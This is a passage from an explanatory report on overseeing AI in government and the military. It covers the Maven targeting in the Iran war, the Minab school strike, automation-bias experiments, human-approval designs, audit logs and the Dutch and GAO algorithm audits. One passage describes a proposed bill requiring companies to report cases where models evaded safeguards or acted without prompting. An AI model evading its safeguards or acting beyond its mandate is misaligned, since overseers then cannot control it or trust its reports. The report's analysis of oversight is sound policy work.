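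The clause is about capability, so a supplier's promises don't satisfy it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off. To satisfy the clause, an agency would need to keep a copy of the model on servers that it or a trusted contractor controls, and decide for itself when to install a new version. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Claude already worked much like this at the Pentagon.

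A clause that stops suppliers from withdrawing a model gives commanders the assurance they need that their software will still work tomorrow, but it applies even when the supplier discovers a dangerous fault. If a company learns that its model misreads a common map symbol and marks hospitals as depots, it can warn the agency and offer a corrected version, but only the agency can take the faulty one out of service. Suppliers should therefore also have a duty to report faults quickly, and agencies a duty to act on the reports.

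Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed reporting requirements for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. Under their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, these companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. If it passed, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

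The bill would give the Pentagon a better basis for judging a supplier than trust in its chief executive. Companies would have to report flaws in a model and worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. This deadline is weak because a company could take two months to reach that conclusion and still report on time. The bill's reporting duties fall on the companies, and it does not limit what the Pentagon may do with their models.

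## Human approval of AI recommendations

In their dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic both said they did not want weapons that kill without human involvement. "Involvement" can mean at least three things, some of which protect people much better than others.

| Form | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | Before the act takes effect | Nothing happens |
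| Supervision with power to stop | While the system is acting | The act goes ahead |
| Review afterwards | Once the act is over | The act stands |

A caseworker who must click "suspend" before a claimant loses a payment is approving each suspension. A sailor who watches an automatic gun shoot at incoming missiles, and can switch it off, is supervising it. A manager who reads fifty of last month's suspensions is reviewing them afterwards. Officials often call approval having a "human in the loop" and supervision having a "human on the loop".

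The last column of the table matters most. Claimants keep their money if the caseworker goes home ill, whereas the gun keeps firing if the sailor faints. Supervision also depends on the habits of the unit. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The missile's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, but relying on the automated settings was also established practice.

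Reviewing a decision after it has been carried out suits actions that an organisation can undo, which excludes air strikes. An agency can repay a claimant, for example, though the money may arrive too late to stop her losing her flat.

### Judgement or control

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many campaigners and some governments want "meaningful human control" instead. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack any radar of a certain model. She has studied the test results, chosen the valley and the hours, and checked that no civilian site there uses that radar. This may be enough judgement under the directive, although nobody will look at a radar before the drone destroys it. It would not satisfy most versions of meaningful human control, which require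 someone to know what the drone is about to hit and be able to call it off.

The American phrase is usefully flexible, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't approve every shot. But in a letter published by the AI policy group ARI (2026), a coalition of faith groups calls the Pentagon's guidance "ill-defined" and objects that the secretary can change it without Congress. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's January AI strategy apparently removed the requirement. That is probably too strong. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, so the requirement seems to have survived on paper.

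Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covers AI that helps armies decide whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians, as well as weapons that fire by themselves. As a standard for human control, "meaningful" is no easier to define than "appropriate". An officer who approves forty targets in two minutes is in control in the sense that he could refuse any of them. Whether that control is meaningful depends on what he knows and how long he has to decide, and neither term specifies how much knowledge or time is enough.

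### What approval depends on

A person's approval stops a wrong recommendation only if that person can tell that it is wrong, has time to look, is free to refuse, and does refuse. Suppose each of these conditions holds in 80 per cent of the cases where the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A reviewer who does fairly well on every count would therefore still miss about 59 per cent of the errors.

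Many governments have written rules that assume all four conditions are met. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. These were 23 laws or bills, eight guidance documents, and ten documents about controversial risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green found three approaches to the human's role. The mildest restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Another stresses that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm. The strictest requires "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition.

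Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably do any of the jobs the policies give them. An oversight requirement that doesn't work can do harm, because an agency may justify adopting a poor algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails. Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval through a public process before using it.

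The 41 documents came from searches, academic literature and news stories, so they are not a random sample of the world's policies. The research also predates today's chat assistants. But the demand for evidence is sound, because an agency that relies on human approval should know what share of errors its reviewers catch. The American rules for high-impact AI require oversight but do not require that figure.

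### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which psychologists call errors of commission and omission. A caseworker might suspend a claim because its fraud score is high, although the file contains an innocent explanation (commission), or approve an obviously forged claim because the software didn't flag it (omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

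Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

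People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for people with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. However, only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable and experienced group rests on few people. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because half the advice was good.

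In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Trials with AI advice in the easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
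| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is more useful because the AI was wrong in only about half of the trials. That row also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. On this evidence, cadets were less than half as likely as similar civilians to follow bad advice.

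That is encouraging, and better than Green's conclusion would suggest. But the reviewers' task was much easier in the experiment than it would be in a real targeting office. Every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer usually sees the software's recommendation first. In the easier rounds, participants could always check the answer against a guide. No commander was waiting for them to finish, and disagreeing had no consequences for them, so the experiment could not test whether people feel free to refuse. It also didn't measure errors of omission. The cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suspect, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences could explain the result.

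Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which makes about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so the rejections seem to include cases where cadets gave the right answer, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer.

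Rejecting a system's correct advice can be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew substituted their own wrong judgement under extreme stress. Training crews only to doubt their computers would make such a disaster more likely.

People may review recommendations less carefully when the software is reliable. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 300 good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

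### The arithmetic of approval

The number of wrong recommendations that get through depends on how many the AI makes (N), the share that are wrong (e) and the share of those that reviewers catch (c):

wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations with an error rate of 5 per cent, and reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors. Reviewers then stop 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations, and the other 30 go ahead. An agency can tolerate 30 mistakes in letters asking people for a missing document, but with air strikes, 30 mistakes mean 30 attacks on the wrong place.

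The 40 per cent catch rate is an assumption. The cadets did far better, in easier conditions, and a tired night shift might do far worse. Under the formula, an organisation can cut the 30 errors to 15 by raising the catch rate to 70 per cent or by halving the AI's error rate. Halving the error rate may well be easier, because engineers can retrain a model, while training people to be more attentive has limited effect.

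Now suppose the AI improves until only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers grow so complacent that they catch just 10 per cent of those errors. In every 1,000 recommendations, they catch one error and miss nine. People are much safer than before because fewer errors get through, but if the reviewers spend half an hour on each recommendation, they work 500 hours to catch one error.

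Time also limits review. A single reviewer who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, even working without sleep. If each target needs 30 minutes, the reviews would take 500 hours in total. Finishing them in a day would require about 21 reviewers working without pause, or 63 each working one eight-hour shift.

### Maven in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours.

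Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined intelligence data, identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and suggested how to attack and with what munitions. ABC 17 News reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, showed in a video how the software moves possible targets into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. By this account, a person still approves the targets.

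The figure of 86 seconds per target does not show how long officers spent on each one, because more than one person would have reviewed the targets and staff had probably prepared many of them long before the war. The Pentagon has not published how many officers checked targets on the first day or how long they took. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and does not directly create targets. This is a smaller role than "generating 1,000 targets" suggests, although a point of interest can quickly become a target if the officer agrees.

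How much time reviewers have to check each strike depends partly on how many reviewers the military assigns. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Spending half an hour reviewing each one would have required seven reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 22 people working in shifts. The first day would have required 63 people, and a commander who chooses when to start a war can arrange extra staff for that day. Kahn and colleagues note that an Army corps with Maven and twenty people matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The Army could keep 63 of those 2,000 posts for checking and still save most of the labour. Kane and Chaudhry cite a more recent pace for Maven of 5,000 targets in a day, which would require more than 300 reviewers.

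People who defend AI targeting usually rely on human approval too. According to Task & Purpose, retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The distinction is reasonable, but the software effectively controls the chain if the approving officer accepts every target it recommends.

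On 16 September 2026, five witnesses discussed this problem at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members. The witnesses, who came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, warned that a person's approval may not ensure control because AI leaves less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). No one from the Pentagon or Palantir, the company behind Maven, was on the witness list, so the hearing was a good guide to the critics' concerns but could not establish how officers had approved targets in Iran.

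One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that commanders mainly use these systems to produce as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its programmers intended and that people may be unable to keep up. If they are right, a more capable model won't solve the problem, because it could produce an even longer list of targets.

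### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed.

The evidence is strong that the United States carried out the strike and that its intelligence was out of date. Just Security reported that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to old target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school, which had a website, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show a wall separating the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty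 International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

Some American analysts noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of American press reports. They recorded the change in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, and the information never reached the people who needed it.

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. By September, the press reported that Pentagon investigators had found that excessive reliance on AI was one of the causes. 凤凰网 reported that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir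 replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People failed to keep the database up to date, so the original error was human. But if staff assumed the data were current because no warning appeared, they also made an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment did not measure.

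The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) complicates this explanation. It cites three sources who told CNN that the target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The alerts may have been in different software from Maven, or may have been general reminders that nobody connected with the school. But if officials knowingly skipped the check, the main problem was pressure to move quickly rather than misplaced trust in a computer.

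Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. That is probably right, given how the military normally approves strikes, but it is not a finding of the inquiry. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school, and 46 senators sent a similar request. The Pentagon may not be able to answer fully. When reporters asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

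Even so, the case shows how approval can fail when everyone follows the procedure. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. If the software and the officer rely on the same old record, the officer's agreement provides almost no additional check. A quick look at a recent satellite photograph might have saved the school, while a longer review of the same record would not have.

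Three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, and that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI. But the stale record at Minab seems to have come from human analysts, so an officer could have satisfied that rule by checking the target against it. The bill would protect people better if it required a recent source that the software had not already used.

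### Reports about Israel's Lavender system

Claims about rushed human approval became widely known during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence sources told the magazine they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Just Security also cites reporting that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

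The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect. Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

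Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records. The denial describes what the rules required, while the sources described what officers did, so both could be partly true. The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer is also not very reassuring, because if commanders decided to accept a high risk of misidentifying people, a careful officer could follow every rule and still approve many wrong targets. Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI* that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians.

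### When nobody has time to approve

Civilian agencies also face the staffing problem, though with less deadly consequences. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said staff and budget cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let AI agents do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a sound risk framework, a well-protected network and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and wanted to keep people in the loop.

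Rojas was speaking about his own department's resources, and his remarks do not show that the government has abandoned human approval. His proposal is reasonable for routine tasks that staff can easily reverse. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 support requests a day and sends one in 200 to the wrong team. If each check took one minute, checking every request would take about 167 hours a day and prevent 50 minor delays. It makes more sense to let the agent sort the requests and have people correct the mistakes.

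The same reasoning doesn't apply to decisions to stop someone's benefits, because limiting the AI system's privileges doesn't help determine whether a particular claimant is honest. An agency that lacks the staff to review these decisions properly should make fewer of them with AI, or use some of the money the software saves to pay for reviewers.

### Designs that improve review

Many organisations try to improve approval by telling reviewers to be careful or by having the software explain its advice. The effect of instructions wears off over time. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The same research supports designs that make people engage with the evidence and check it independently.

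One such design records the reviewer's judgement before showing the advice, as both aircraft experiments did. A caseworker would read the claim and choose "suspend" or "pay", and only then see the model's score. If the score disagreed with her choice, she would review the claim again or pass it to a colleague. This makes it harder for her to adopt the model's answer without thinking, and it lets the agency measure how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing the score. It also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. An agency could limit the extra work by using this design for every serious decision but only a random tenth of the others.

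This is harder for targeting software, which searches thousands of images that no officer has time to view. But once the software has picked a building, the system can show an officer recent pictures of it without the label "naval facility" and prompt the officer to identify it. An officer who sees a football pitch and brightly painted walls might identify the building as a school.

Another approach is to plant errors. Airport software already does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage and recording which ones screeners notice. A benefits agency could add invented claims containing known mistakes to its reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent, which is a much better basis for policy than an assumption. Planted errors also keep reviewers alert when the AI rarely makes mistakes.

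Planted errors are dangerous in war because a planted target that reviewers miss could lead to a real attack. Armed forces should therefore use them only in exercises or in a copy of the queue that is not connected to any weapon. An agency needs a similar barrier so that no real person loses a payment because of a test. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot tractors labelled as tanks may still miss a school with an out-of-date record.

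The third design is a cap on volume. If an office has six reviewers on duty at all times and each target needs 30 minutes, the software should release no more than 288 targets a day. When the queue is full, commanders must add reviewers or wait. Without a cap, the software can release targets faster than reviewers can check them properly, and reviewers keep up by looking less closely, without anyone having to decide on or admit the lower standard.

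A faster procedure, with its own limit, is justified for moving targets because, as commanders will point out, an enemy missile launcher may drive away within ten minutes. It is not justified for buildings, since a naval base and the school next to it will still be there in half an hour.

These designs help little if refusing is harder than approving. In many systems, a reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a justification to reject it. At the end of a long shift, that difference alone will change some decisions. Asking for a short reason for either decision removes the difference. Supervisors should also check how often each reviewer refuses, because someone who has approved 2,000 recommendations in a row from an AI with a 5 per cent error rate has probably approved about 100 wrong ones.

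## Records, inspection and audit

A supervisor can notice that a reviewer has approved 2,000 recommendations in a row only if the software recorded the approvals. Auditors need such records even more, because they usually arrive months later and have to work out what happened from whatever the organisation saved.

Several groups may examine an AI system once it is running.

| Who checks | Powers | Access to records | Audience |
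|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, by the team that runs the system | Can change the system or switch it off | Everything the system records | The team and its managers |
| Internal audit, by a separate unit of the same organisation | Tests and recommends | Whatever the organisation's leaders allow | The leaders, and seldom anyone else |
| Inspector general of a US agency | Audits, investigates and recommends, and can subpoena contractors' documents | A legal right to the agency's records, with some exceptions in defence | The agency's head, Congress and usually the public |
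| National audit office, such as GAO | Audits and compares agencies, and recommends | A legal right to records, which agencies may resist | The legislature and the public |

The team that runs a fraud model might check every morning what share of claims the model flagged overnight. If the share jumps from 5 to 12 per cent, the team can switch the model off that morning. Nobody else in the table can act that fast. But the team is checking its own work, so monitoring is not an audit, and people who chose a model may be slow to admit it is failing. Internal auditors are more independent, although they answer to the same leaders as the people they criticise. Inspectors general and audit offices are more independent still, but they can only recommend changes.

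### What a log must contain

Suppose a man applies for help with his rent, which is available to people who earn less than $1,800 a month. A model recommends refusing him and a caseworker agrees. The agency's log has this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Recommendation at 10:42:07 on 3 March, refusal at 10:44:19 |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Input | Application form, giving an income of $1,450 a month |
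| Retrieved data | Last year's tax record, giving an income of $2,150 a month |
| Output | Refuse, because income is above the limit |
| Human action | Caseworker 117 opened the form but not the tax record, then chose "refuse" |
| Permission used | Caseworker role, which covers decisions on rent claims |

An auditor can use the log to reconstruct the mistake in the man's claim. The income on his form was right because his employer had cut his hours in January, but the model relied on an older tax record. The caseworker had the authority to refuse the claim, but took 132 seconds and never opened the record that would have shown how old the tax figure was. The auditor then reruns version 4.2 of the model with the same form and an up-to-date tax record, and it recommends payment, which shows that the old record caused the wrong recommendation. She can also search the log for every other claim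 in which version 4.2 used last year's income instead of a lower figure on the form, so that the agency can reopen them.

Suppose instead that the log omitted the model version, and that the agency had moved its offices from version 4.2 to version 4.3 one at a time during March without recording the dates. The auditor runs the claim through 4.3, the only version still installed, and it recommends payment even with the old tax record. Version 4.2 may have had a fault that the supplier has since fixed, or this office may already have had 4.3 and something else went wrong that morning. The auditor can't tell which, or whether the model that processed the claim was the one that reviewers had tested and approved. She also can't separate the refusals that came from a faulty version from the others.

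The man would probably still win his appeal, because the form and the tax record are enough to show that the agency used the wrong income. The missing version mostly harms people who never appealed, since nobody can now find them by searching for the fault.

Without the retrieved data, the auditor would see a form with an income of $1,450 and a refusal for earning too much, but would not know where the higher figure came from. The tax authority may have updated its database since then, so the log needs a copy of the record as it was on 3 March. It also needs the output, because many language models can give different answers to the same question.

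A thorough log is one more sensitive file for the agency to protect. This one contains a man's income and tax history. The agency also has to decide how long to keep it. The EU's minimum of six months would be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes eleven months. The people who run the system should not be able to edit the log, since they have the most reason to hide a failure. Even a thorough log does not show whether the caseworker was thinking about the claim.

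A Dutch case that did not involve AI shows what happens without a record of changes. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a review of the justice ministry by the national audit office, describes how staff at the judicial information service changed the names attached to some convictions when they thought a judgment named the wrong person. They kept no list of the cases they changed. In 2017, the service decided to stop making these changes and put such cases on a waiting list instead. The list had grown to at least 867 cases by 2024, and the total is still unknown. The cases of two people detained because of wrong names came to light in 2025 only because current or former staff passed on tips.

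Good logs can also provide evidence that someone did not enter a system. GAO investigated whether staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had entered human resources systems at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers. The board had never completed five of the access requests because the DOGE staff did not pick up the laptops they needed. GAO then checked the sign-in logs for their accounts and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. This is strong evidence that those accounts were not used in that period, but it would not reveal someone using a colleague's password.

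### How much can a sample catch?

Auditors can't read every entry, so they usually check a sample. If they pick a share *s* of all actions at random, and *k* of the actions were improper, the chance of catching at least one improper action is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose an agency's system took 10,000 actions last year, of which 20 were improper, and an auditor checks 100 of them (1 per cent) at random. Her chance of catching at least one improper action is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, she would have to check about 1,400 actions, or 14 per cent.

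Random samples are much better at detecting common faults than rare ones. If 300 of the 10,000 actions had been improper, the same 100 checks would have caught at least one about 95 per cent of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that a system does not go wrong often, but poor evidence that it never does. That may be enough for letters about missing forms, but not for air strikes, where a single improper action may kill dozens of people.

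The auditor can improve her chances by checking the claims most likely to have been improperly refused. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims contain conflicting income figures, and 15 of the 20 improper refusals are among them. If she spends all 100 checks on that group, her chance of catching at least one rises to about 79 per cent. But she can no longer use her results to estimate the error rate for the whole system, because she checked only suspicious claims.

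Software can also check every entry for simple faults, such as a refusal from an account that had no permission to refuse. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests having a second AI system audit all of the first one's decisions and pass unusual ones to people. This would avoid the sampling problem, but only for mistakes the second system can recognise. If both systems rely on the same outdated tax record, the second will miss the resulting mistakes even if it checks every claim.

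### The Dutch test of nine algorithms

An auditor also needs criteria to test a system against. GAO published a framework for this in June 2021, with four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, lists 31 key practices under these principles, such as setting clear goals, documenting where data came from and assessing performance against defined measures. GAO pairs each practice with questions and procedures for auditors. Agencies can use the framework to assess themselves, but it does not require them to pass any test.

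The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has done more than most audit offices to apply such criteria to working systems. It developed its own framework for *Understanding algorithms* (2021), then used it to audit nine algorithms at nine organisations. Its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three met all the basic requirements and six did not.

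| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Alerts local councils to welfare payments they should check | Passed |
| Tax service's benefits department | Helps decide claims for rent benefit | Failed on IT controls |
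| Enterprise agency | Scores the risk of applications for pandemic business support | Failed on IT controls |
| Social insurance bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Failed on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several counts, including unclear responsibilities with its supplier |
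| Identity data office | Helps judge the quality of passport photos | Failed on several counts, including no independent check of accuracy |

*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report in Dutch, describes how the auditors assessed governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. Ethics was a fifth perspective, applied across the other four, and covered human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness and explainability. For each perspective, the auditors answered a set of questions and gave scores. They chose algorithms that were already in use, had a large impact on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems, so the failure rate of two in three can't be generalised to the whole Dutch government.

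Many of the failures were ordinary. For example, six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The audit office classed only two of the nine algorithms, the police system and the photo checker, as technically complex. Both failed, but so did four of the seven simple ones, and some of those had a greater direct effect on people. The rent benefit system, for example, could approve a claim without an official looking at it. None of the nine was both complex and able to make decisions automatically, so the audit did not cover the type of system that is probably hardest to test.

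An algorithm could fail a test without having treated anyone unfairly. For example, the auditors found that the police had not checked their system for bias, not that it was biased. They also warned that switching an algorithm off carries risks. The social insurance bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

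The junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings, but the auditors called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). According to written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the minister responsible for the police then asked them to tighten how they recorded their bias checks, and the police set up a working group on the recommendations.

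In later answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister also objected that the auditors had judged the police against the EU's general privacy law, although a separate Dutch law governs police data. The police had concluded that their own law did not require a data protection assessment for this system, but the auditors gave them a fail for not having one. Her complaint is reasonable, because auditors should test an organisation against the rules that bind it, but it does not excuse the missing checks for bias.

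The clearest lasting change is that these audits became routine. By early 2025, the audit office was testing three algorithms in its yearly review of the government, as it had in previous years, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the office counted at least 120 AI systems across government organisations and found little or no attention to the risks in almost half of those cases. At three a year, the office would need at least 40 years to test each system once.

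Systems that were not tested can still have serious faults. In February, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported errors in Oxrec, an algorithm that the probation service used to assess risk. An official could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of it, though she thought this very unlikely. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 about a separate problem, that the algorithm's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling.

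Australia's national audit office examined a single agency, the tax office, in more depth, and concluded in 2025 that its arrangements for governing AI were partly effective. The American tax service's inspector general reported a similar finding a year later.

### What happens to the recommendations

By July 2025, agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations in GAO's 2023 review of AI inventories, according to GAO. Ten of the 19 agencies had agreed with their recommendations, three had partly agreed, four had taken no position, and two had disagreed with one recommendation each. The federal personnel office carried out one recommendation by listing its staff rotation programmes and working out how they could bring in more people with AI skills, which may be useful but does not itself correct a model that makes mistakes.

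Agencies that agreed with GAO's recommendations did not always act quickly, even when some of the unfinished work was quite simple. By September 2025, Veterans Affairs had still not completed its inventory as recommended, Harris told the subcommittee. The department later reported almost half of the government's high-impact AI uses.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024) found a similar delay at the office that leads the department's work on AI. In February 2022, the deputy secretary ordered that a directive setting out the office's role be ready by 1 June that year, but it was still a draft in June 2024. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it required and a shortage of staff to publish policy. They also said people were confused about the office's responsibilities.

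The inspector general recommended that the office publish an overdue plan for carrying out its AI strategy, and that it finish the directive and a related instruction. The office produced the approved plan before the final report came out in November 2024, so the inspector general closed the first recommendation. The second was still open but classed as "resolved", meaning that managers had agreed to act but had not yet done so.

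This evaluation may have had an effect before publication, because the evaluators noticed that the office worked harder on its policies once they began asking questions. They had also planned to examine how the office buys and develops AI, but dropped that part to concentrate on the missing documents. The evaluation is therefore useful evidence about the Pentagon's documentation, but it contains almost nothing about whether the Pentagon's AI works.

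On this evidence, audits have led agencies to write plans, tighten procedures and correct some of their lists. None of the follow-ups shows that a model became more accurate or that anyone got back a payment they had wrongly lost. This may be partly because auditors seldom go back to measure these outcomes. An audit office could find out whether a model had become more accurate by asking for its error rate on the first visit and again two years later.

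### When agencies withhold the records

GAO has a legal right to see agencies' records, but a recent audit showed how much it depends on their cooperation. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined DOGE's access to data at six agencies. The audit concerned people, not AI, but anyone auditing an AI system would also need to know who had which permissions and what they did with them.

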